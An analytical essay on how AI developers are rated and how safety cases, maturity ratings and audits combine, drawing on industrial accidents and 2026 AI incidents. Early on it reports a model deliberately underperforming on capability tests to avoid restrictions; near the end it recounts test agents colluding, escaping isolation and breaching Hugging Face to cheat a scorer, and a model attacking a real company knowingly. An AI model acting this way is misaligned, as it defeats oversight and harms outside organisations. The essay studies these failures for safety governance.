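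Frontier models fit these conditions badly. Developers release new models every few months, often with new abilities, so a good record with one model is weak evidence about the next. The same model may both answer homework questions and edit production code, and requirements that are enough for the first use may be far from enough for the second. There are also few severe accidents to learn from, so the people who write the rules have to guess at many of the lessons. Those people often work for the developer, which has a commercial interest in rules that its next product can meet.

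Unlike a boiler, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being inspected. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, evaluated a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex and reported that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities. In some cases, the model's written reasoning was about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A rule that requires a developer to run a capability test therefore depends on the model trying to do well.

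## What a maturity rating establishes

When the coding agent does badly on a test, someone on the developer's staff has to notice, report the result and persuade a manager to delay the launch. An assessor who rates the company's maturity wants to know whether its staff do this reliably, whatever the product. How much the assessor can learn depends on the evidence, and the people who now rate AI developers rely mostly on what the companies publish.

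### How a maturity model works

A maturity model's designers list the practices they expect of a good organisation and sort them into levels. They then decide what evidence would show that an organisation has reached each level, and choose a rule for combining the findings into one rating. In the Capability Maturity Model for software, the practices fall into 18 groups, such as project planning, training and defect prevention. Each group belongs to a level from 2 to 5, and level 1 requires nothing. The last column below gives invented findings about safety testing at the coding agent's developer.

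| Level | Name | Meaning | What an assessor might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | People improvise, and success depends on individuals | An engineer tests an agent if the idea occurs to them |
| 2 | Repeatable | Each project plans and tracks its work | Each team has a test plan and keeps its results |
| 3 | Defined | The whole organisation uses a standard process | Every team follows one test procedure, and new staff learn it |
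| 4 | Managed | Managers measure the process and control it | The company knows what share of planted faults its tests catch, and investigates when the share falls |
| 5 | Optimizing | Staff use the measurements to keep improving | Staff trace each missed fault to its cause and change the tests |

To place a company on this scale, a trained team reads its procedures, interviews staff and examines work from several projects. The team has to see that people follow the procedures, because otherwise a company that ignored its procedures could earn the same rating as one that followed them.

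A company reaches a level only if it satisfies every group of practices at that level and below. Level 3 adds seven groups, so a company that satisfies only six of them stays at level 2, however well it does on those six.

The rating does not depend on any one product, so the coding agent's developer would stay at level 3 even if it started letting the agent change production code without human approval.

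Outsiders who publish scorecards of AI developers award points for practices and average them. These scorecards are not maturity models in this sense, because they don't define levels that a company must reach in order, and the scorers can't watch the company's staff at work. Like a maturity rating, a scorecard covers a company rather than a system. Other trackers rate the systems themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one that compares how models behave as autonomous agents, which is a form of product testing.

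### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score.

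| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
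| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest possible standard, with five levels in between. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, another first scored governance, and two more checked the results. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with one can say where it thinks the raters went wrong.

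Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve has on each criterion. They report 51% in the abstract and 54% in the results. The difference comes from risk analysis, where the best achievable score is 28% in the summary and 39% in the results. OpenAI alone scored 28% in that dimension, so 54% looks like the right figure. Even that may be a little high, because picking the best of twelve scores on every criterion favors scores where the raters were too generous.

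The raters found similar gaps at almost all the companies. Nine of the twelve scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, the form used for the coding agent's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

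SaferAI rated companies only on their frameworks. It left out model cards and published research because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something a company did once. A low score therefore shows that a company has promised little in writing, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it may do more in private. A company may also do less than it promised, and they note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

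The raters also checked whether a framework commits to a process, but not whether the process is good. Anthropic scored 75% on external audits for promising what amounts to a compliance report, in which outsiders review about once a year only whether the company followed its procedures. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

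These scores rate companies' documents, but they are easily mistaken for ratings of what the companies do. SaferAI's scale encourages this mistake by describing the top score as "exemplary" implementation, which nobody can observe by reading a policy. Semafor covered an earlier round, published in July 2025, under the headline *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The practices may well be lacking, but the raters had read only the documents.

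The scores also go out of date. The raters assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and in February 2026 the company replaced it with a version without the earlier promise to pause development unilaterally.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, uses a wider range of evidence. For its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. The table shows the results overall and for three of the domains.

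| Company | Score | Grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered FLI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D | No |
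| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | No |

The scores follow the American system, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on. FLI's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give a C. The C is consistent with the rest of the table, where FLI rounds each score down to a grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI fell 0.02 short of it, and Anthropic fell 0.04 short of a B-.

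FLI's staff collected the evidence up to 3 June 2026. It included policies, model cards, research papers, safety benchmark results, and press reports about lawsuits, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. They also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies answered. FLI can't verify what companies write about themselves and assumes that official reports are true.

The experts gave each company a grade in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. FLI averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means everyone chose C or the panel split between A and F.

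A company that doesn't answer the survey gives the experts less information, and answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. This makes xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh harder to interpret. The experts criticised xAI for serious harms, including sexual images of real people produced by its model Grok, but this was also the first time the company hadn't answered. The experts also disagreed on how to treat missing information about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found too little to assess, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

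Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as whether a developer stops users from training the safeguards out of a model. But a developer of open models can still publish a safety framework, and SaferAI lists Mistral among the companies that promised one in 2024 and have not produced it.

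eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that businesses choosing a supplier use the index to compare how AI companies govern themselves. It warns that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

### Where raters disagree

SaferAI put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also gave DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 5%. FLI also placed DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

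Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored explicit commitments, while the other two ratings also counted things like safety research. Meta's framework sets out threat scenarios in some detail, whereas DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues consider the three ratings complementary because they measure different things.

That explains much of the gap, but it also means a reader can't treat any of these numbers as a company's overall maturity. Raters still disagree to some extent when they look at the same thing. For its safety frameworks domain, FLI used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but the experts gave DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The comparison isn't exact, because companies had revised their frameworks by then.

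Scores also depend heavily on the checklist, so a company could accurately quote different scores and leave very different impressions. An early scorecard from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies with 42 policies recommended by the UK government, and the best company met 82% of them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83% on the White House commitments, which it had helped to make. SaferAI gave it 33% on a deliberately ambitious standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their practices.

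SaferAI and FLI both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. FLI borrowed part of SaferAI's method and both read many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the ranking than agreement between two independent assessments would be.

### What an average hides

Suppose a rater scores two companies on planning, testing, staff training and containment. Containment here means security that stops anyone from stealing a model and stops the model from copying itself elsewhere.

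| | Planning | Testing | Training | Containment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| Company B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The averages are equal, but Company A has no containment. Its other strengths don't make up for that, because anyone who steals the model can run it without the company's monitoring or well-trained staff.

Changing the weights breaks the tie, but in a direction that depends on the rater's choice. If containment gets 40% of the weight and the other dimensions get 20% each, the scores are:

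Company A: 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 = 48

Company B: 60

If the 40% goes to testing instead, and containment gets 20%, Company A comes out ahead:

Company A: 0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 0 = 64

Company B: 60

In SaferAI's ratings, xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, but xAI scored only 5% on risk treatment, against NVIDIA's 14%. xAI scored zero on containment, a part of risk treatment, because its framework says only that the company has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon, with nearly three pages of detail on containment, scored 74%. The ranking also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the other dimensions for 20% each, DeepMind would overtake Meta, with about 22% to Meta's 21%.

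The software maturity model's rule, under which one gap limits the whole rating, would expose Company A's gap. But the rule can be too harsh when the missing practice is minor, and it discards information about the other practices. Publishing the separate scores, as SaferAI and FLI do, avoids both problems, though news reports tend to lead with the total.

An average can also rise while something important gets worse. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition, Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.66, OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.28, DeepMind's from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta's from 1.06 to 1.32. The 2026 edition also reports that all four companies have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Improvements elsewhere may have outweighed this, or the higher scores may come from changes to the panel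 and the indicators.

### Does maturity predict outcomes?

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 products developed by one IT firm and found that products developed when the firm had a higher level on the Capability Maturity Model were of higher quality. The additional process took effort, but fixing fewer defects saved more, so development took less time and effort overall.

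Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) later examined 7,545 defects from projects at a major software firm to see whether better processes remove only the easy mistakes. They found that severe defects also became less likely, especially in large or complex systems. The benefit was smaller when the software's requirements were ambiguous or incomplete.

That last finding is a reason for caution about AI, since nobody can write complete requirements for a general-purpose model. Each study also covered a single firm, where something else, such as better managers, could have improved both the process and the products. Researchers can study ordinary defects because there are thousands of them, but there are far fewer catastrophes to study.

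For AI developers, the link between ratings and outcomes is still an assumption. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median framework and the best available provisions could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". The assumption is plausible because a company that has decided in advance who can stop a launch is more likely to stop one. But a company could improve its score just by rewriting its policy.

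The assumption would be hard to test with so few companies. Suppose six highly rated companies each have a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year, and six poorly rated companies each have a 20% chance. Even with this large difference in risk, if the incidents are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least as many highly rated companies as poorly rated ones will have an incident in any one year.

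The companies also differ in how much harm their models could do. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-rated companies, broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. A company with weaker models might have avoided such an incident without being any more careful, so these incidents don't show that the ratings are worthless. A fair test of the ratings would compare companies with similarly capable models. For the FLI index, the test would also have to use incidents from after the grading, since the experts already mark companies down for past ones.

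### The case for rating the organisation

A test result is worth more when it comes from an organisation that would have reported a bad one. Suppose two developers each announce that their coding agent passed a safety test, and that a safe agent would get a reported pass 95% of the time at either company. At the first company, an unsafe agent would get a reported pass only 5% of the time. At the second, managers under pressure repeat a failed test until the agent passes, so an unsafe agent would get a reported pass 60% of the time. A reader who starts out undecided should then believe that the agent is safe with probability:

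First company: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

Second company: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

The two announcements could be identical. To tell them apart, the reader needs to know about the companies, such as whether staff keep every result and whether outside testers can publish without permission. This is why DeepMind's outside reviewers argued that product evidence alone could not justify deployment.

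The scorecards contain some evidence of this kind, mostly in the individual scores. SaferAI gave all twelve companies a zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic had a clearly designated executive responsible for risk. FLI's experts looked at conduct as well as policy. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

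Honest evidence also has to reach someone who can act on it in time. OpenAI told FLI that some external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. For a coding agent that works inside its developer's network, much of the danger would come before those results. FLI also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its safety advisory group, and could not determine which body at DeepMind can stop a deployment without executives' agreement.

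Aviation regulators require safety management systems for similar reasons. A flight test can show that an aircraft handles well, but not whether the airline will ground it when a mechanic reports a crack. Under a safety management system, a company names an executive who is accountable for safety, looks for hazards, checks that its precautions are working, and trains its staff to report problems. US airlines have had to operate such systems since 2018, and in 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the requirement to charter operators and the main aircraft manufacturers.

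Reading the manual is not enough to find out whether a safety management system works. In 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA reported on safety management at Boeing, which had adopted such a system voluntarily. After more than 250 interviews, the panel described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and found that complicated, frequently changing procedures had confused staff. People rating an AI company from its published documents could easily miss problems like these.

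The FAA also certifies each aircraft design, so an airline with an excellent safety management system still can't carry passengers in an aircraft whose design has no certificate.

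## What accidents and incidents show about each document

When a certified aircraft crashes, investigators can find out which documents its operator held and what conclusions they contained. A single accident supports only some of the broad lessons people often draw from these findings.

### What one failure can prove

Suppose an official claims that every oil platform that passes its inspections is safe from explosions. One inspected platform that explodes refutes this. The same applies to any claim of this form:

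for every system x, if x has the document, then x is safe

Claims about probability are harder to refute. The coding agent's safety case put the chance of a serious breach below 1 in 1,000 a year, and a breach in the first year could just be very bad luck. It would still be strong evidence against the case. The hypothetical reviewer was 95% confident in the argument, and thought the chance of a breach was 1 in 1,000 if the argument was right and 1 in 10 if it was wrong. After a breach in the first year, the reviewer's confidence should be:

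(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

One accident can therefore destroy confidence in the safety case for the system involved, but it is much weaker evidence about safety cases that other people wrote for other systems.

An accident also can't show how often a type of document works, because nobody holds an inquiry into an explosion that didn't happen. Suppose that eight of the last ten platform accidents happened on platforms with a safety case. That sounds damning, but it depends on how many platforms have one:

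| Share of all platforms with a safety case | Accident rate with a safety case, compared with the rate without |
|---|---|
| 50% | Four times as high |
| 80% | The same |
| 99% | About one twenty-fifth |

Even these comparisons could mislead, because regulators tend to demand safety cases for the most dangerous plants. Accident reports therefore can't fill the gap in evidence about whether safety cases work, a gap that Sujan and colleagues also note.

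An accident report is useful for finding out how a document failed. The document may have contained an error, the danger may have been outside its scope, or the people running the system may have ignored it. A regulator who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know which of these happened. But investigators already know the outcome, which makes the missed warnings look more obvious than they were at the time.

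### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the disaster probably began when the night shift started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve and put a loosely fitted plate over the opening. Gas liquids leaked out and ignited.

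The platform's operator, Occidental, had a written procedure to prevent this kind of mistake. It required workers to fill in a permit for each maintenance job and tell the next shift which equipment was out of service. Cullen found that staff regularly failed to follow it. Managers assumed the procedure was working because nobody reported any problems.

A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. In his 1990 report, Cullen called the inspections superficial and found that they had missed faults that were easy to find. The inspectorate was short of staff, but he doubted that more visits of the same kind would have solved the problem. Inspectors checked samples of equipment and paperwork, so they learned little about how well the company managed safety.

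Cullen also criticised the rules. Many prescribed a particular solution instead of the result it had to achieve, and some were out of date because the technology had changed. He worried that companies would put compliance ahead of wider safety. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, that it managed safety adequately, and that people could shelter and escape in an emergency. Onshore plants with major hazards already had to do something similar. Britain made safety cases compulsory offshore in regulations of 1992.

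Piper Alpha shows that passing an inspection is not enough. It is weaker evidence against detailed rules, because staff broke a sensible rule and a more thorough inspector might have caught them. The accident also couldn't show that safety cases would do better, because British platforms didn't have to have them yet. Cullen recommended safety cases for a separate reason, which was that an operator who has to justify its own precautions will look harder for hazards.

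Cullen later led the inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. Train operators had needed safety cases for several years by then. According to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), witnesses told the inquiry that operators relied on outside consultants to write their safety cases, and produced them mainly to satisfy the regulations. A former railway inspector testified that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. On the railways, the safety case had become very like the compliance regime that Cullen had wanted it to replace offshore.

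### The Nimrod safety case

Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft circled over Piper Alpha to help coordinate the rescue, as Haddon-Cave recalled in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board.

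Unlike Piper Alpha, the Nimrod had a safety case. The manufacturer had finished it in March 2005, after nearly four years of work and at a cost of more than £400,000, according to Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

The manufacturer had listed the fatal hazard, but Haddon-Cave found that 40% of the risks, including this one, had not been properly resolved when the manufacturer handed over the supposedly completed safety case at a PowerPoint presentation. Nobody at the base where the Nimrods were stationed had helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed, so the people who maintained the aircraft had no chance to point out what was missing.

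Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the chance of a catastrophic fire somewhere in the fleet were the same every year, 30 years without one would give a 95% upper bound of:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5% a year

The chance also changed from year to year. The aircraft were getting older, the air force was using them more heavily, and engineers had modified them, including for in-flight refuelling. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to treat the leaks as normal.

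Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally, and called the result "paper safety". The safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. They were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out what could make it unsafe, which is close to Leveson's objection about confirmation bias. Auditors checked how a safety case had been produced but not whether it was right.

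He still wanted to keep safety cases, and made several recommendations for improving them:

- The armed services and their regulator should write and maintain the cases themselves instead of paying industry to do it.
- The people who fly and maintain the equipment should have a major role.
- Each case should be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger, with a single register of risks behind it.
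- The name should change to "risk case", to remind people that the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and rejected the other four, including the new name, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority (2014).

Most of this advice follows directly from what went wrong, but Haddon-Cave's proposed definition of a risk case is less convincing. He wanted to define it as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. This would have dropped the requirement for the structured argument supported by evidence that lets a reviewer find the weak step. A regulator that helped write the case would also find it harder to challenge it independently.

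The Nimrod accident shows that having a safety case is not enough. It is less clear that the accident counts against safety cases in general, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful one would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. That judgement was made with hindsight, but it is plausible because the manufacturer had already listed the hazard and only had to finish the work.

If defenders of safety cases call every safety case that precedes an accident a bad one, no accident can count against the method. They need to be able to recognise a bad safety case in advance. This was possible with the Nimrod, because anyone who had read the list of unresolved hazards in 2005 and asked who at the base had contributed would have known that the work wasn't finished.

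### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, staff ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in software that the test environment depended on, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

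METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took some internal data and four private code repositories.

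OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation in which agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a software service in the research environment. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

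Agents were back on the internet the next day, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and says its incident-response leaders didn't understand why the message board mattered.

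The outside investigation confirms only part of this account. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read agents' unedited reasoning. The Redwood investigator was Ryan Greenblatt, the critic of safety cases. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their report. Greenblatt (2026) explains in his summary of the *Brief independent investigation* that the investigators did not assess how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI investigated the incident. Most of what is known about why the safeguards failed and why nobody acted on the warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

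### How Anthropic's models reached three real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed the intrusions.

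These models could reach the internet without escaping their test environment. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the environment, had left the connection live. When the models searched for their fictional targets, they found real systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real computers.

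The three models involved behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was not. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic considers the pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but rightly warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

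Anthropic gave a denominator, which accident reports rarely do. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who checked 3,000 random runs would have an 88% chance of finding none of the six. The rate could be much higher in environments with a live connection, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the runs had one.

### Which documents covered the tests

OpenAI had documents of three of the four kinds, or close equivalents, by the time of the Hugging Face attack.

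| Document | What it covered | Was the failure within its scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | How dangerous a model's abilities are, and which safeguards it needs | Partly. A tier describes the model, and does not show that a test environment can contain it |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 | How OpenAI meets its legal duties, mainly for models it has released | Unclear. It covers internal use only "in some cases" |
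| SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification | The company's security controls, within a stated scope | Only if that scope included the research environment |
| Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, July 2026 | Company policies and conduct, on evidence up to 3 June | Only in general terms. OpenAI got a C as a company, and nobody graded its test environment |

A developer assigns a model to a risk tier partly on the basis of tests like the one that went wrong, so it has to run the dangerous test before it knows how dangerous the model is. If it waits for the result before choosing its precautions, it runs the test without them.

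This looks like a failure to recognise a hazard. Anthropic observes that a test environment may seem low-risk when all its targets are fictional. An assessor with that view will list what criminals might do with a released model and leave out what the model might do during the test. Anthropic now concludes that developers increasingly need to secure test environments as well as any other system in which their models run.

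The legal framework and the certificates could all have been accurate, and nothing in the incident shows that OpenAI broke a requirement in either. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect customer data, which is what customers usually want a SOC 2 report to cover, but that would not have helped Hugging Face.

The index's graders had too little evidence. A maturity assessor should want to know how staff pass on a warning and who can stop a test, and OpenAI turned out to be weak on both. But the graders relied on published material and a questionnaire, and the agents' behaviour in May wasn't public, so they had little chance of finding out. An assessor who interviewed the on-call staff might have learned more. Readers couldn't have learned about the misconfigured tests from Anthropic's grade either, though it was the highest in the index.

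### Would a safety case for the tests have helped?

Neither company is known to have had a safety case for its test environment, so any answer is conjecture. The argument would probably have looked something like this:

> Running these hacking tests without the usual safeguards is safe enough, because the agents cannot reach anything outside the test environment.

Anthropic likewise writes that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". On an optimistic view, writing this condition down would have made someone ask for evidence that the environment was sealed, and the answers would have exposed the problem.

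But a safety case could also have repeated everyone else's false assumption that the environment was isolated. At Anthropic, it might have cited the agreement with Irregular as proof that there was no internet connection. At OpenAI, it would have had better evidence, since staff had "tested and validated" the isolated environment, but the environment still had flaws that nobody knew about. The safety case could then have done harm by making managers more confident, as the Nimrod safety case did.

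This objection is much stronger for OpenAI's first failure than for Anthropic's. Someone could easily have checked Anthropic's assumption by trying to reach the internet from the test machines. Anthropic lists carefully checking every connection as one of the measures that might have prevented the incidents. A reviewer who insisted on evidence for each claim would probably have asked for such a check, unless they accepted the contract as evidence. At OpenAI, the flaw was unknown, and any routine check might have missed it.

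A better safety case for OpenAI's tests would have relied on monitoring as well as isolation. Suppose isolation fails in one series of tests in 100, and monitors catch nine out of ten escapes before any harm is done. If the two failures are independent, adding the monitors cuts the chance of harm from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate how well the monitors it had in July would have worked, because it has since improved them with the benefit of hindsight. Even so, anyone who had to explain in a safety case what would happen if isolation failed would have had a good reason to turn the monitors on.

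The warnings are the best argument that a safety case could have helped. An unknown flaw might excuse the belief in May that the agents couldn't get out, but not the same belief in July, because by then staff had seen an agent on the internet, which was direct evidence against the central claim. If the safety case had required testing to stop after any unauthorised connection until someone had revised the argument, the late-May sighting would have stopped testing about six weeks before the attack.

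On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board but let the run continue. A stopping rule in a safety case would have helped only if they had known about it and had the authority to stop the test. Piper Alpha's crew also had a written procedure, which did not prevent the disaster.

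## How AI developers combine the documents

A safety case can use a risk assessment, a compliance report and a maturity rating as evidence, so the coding agent's developer can use all four documents together. The top-level claim is still that the agent has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious security breach in the next twelve months.

### One argument for the coding agent

With invented figures, the argument could have five steps:

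1. A chance of 1 in 1,000 a year is low enough for the company and for the customers who depend on its code.
2. The agent could cause a serious breach in twelve known ways. If the safeguards work as intended, the combined chance is at most 1 in 2,000 a year.
3. The safeguards are in place. An engineer reviews every change to production code, a monitor watches every session, and nobody can alter the agent without approval.
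4. The safeguards work as well as the estimates assume, because staff ran the tests honestly and people act on alarms.
5. Hazards missing from the list add less than another 1 in 2,000 a year.

The risk assessment supplies the target in step 1 and the hazards and estimates in step 2. Compliance evidence supports step 3. Step 4 needs test results, along with evidence from maturity ratings that the company doesn't hide bad results. In the safety case, the company has to justify the target, defend step 5, and explain why the five steps together are enough.

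The estimate for the most likely hazard, a hidden vulnerability, shows how much depends on steps 3 and 4. It came to 1 in 5,000 a year, or 2 × 0.01 × 0.01, where the first 0.01 is the share of vulnerabilities that reviewers miss. Now suppose that 10% of changes skip review because engineers are in a hurry. The chance becomes:

2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) × 0.01 ≈ 0.0022

That is about 1 in 460 a year, so this one hazard takes the agent over its limit. An audit of the change records could have found the problem.

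If the developer has underestimated how often reviewers miss faults, however, an audit would not show it, because every change would still have an approval on file. The developer planted faults in code, counted how many the reviewers caught, and concluded that they miss one in 100. If managers threw out the exercises that went badly and the true rate is one in ten, the chance of a breach by this route is 1 in 500 a year. To find out, someone would have to ask how the company ran the exercises and what happened to the results.

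| Missing part | Steps that lose support | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 and 2 | Staff test and audit safeguards without knowing which hazards matter or how much risk is too much |
| Compliance evidence | 3 | The estimates count safeguards that staff skip or switch off |
| Maturity evidence | 4 | A good test result may be the best of several attempts, and an alarm may go unanswered |
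| Safety case | 5 and the conclusion | Nobody has argued that the list is complete or that the steps are enough, and nobody notices when they stop being true |

A favourable safety case, risk assessment, compliance report and maturity rating support different steps of an argument, and the conclusion needs every step. If a reader has 90% confidence in each document and the doubts are independent, they can be only about 66% confident in the conclusion. The documents can be mistaken for separate proofs of the same conclusion. If each could prove it alone, and each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four were wrong would be only 1 in 10,000.

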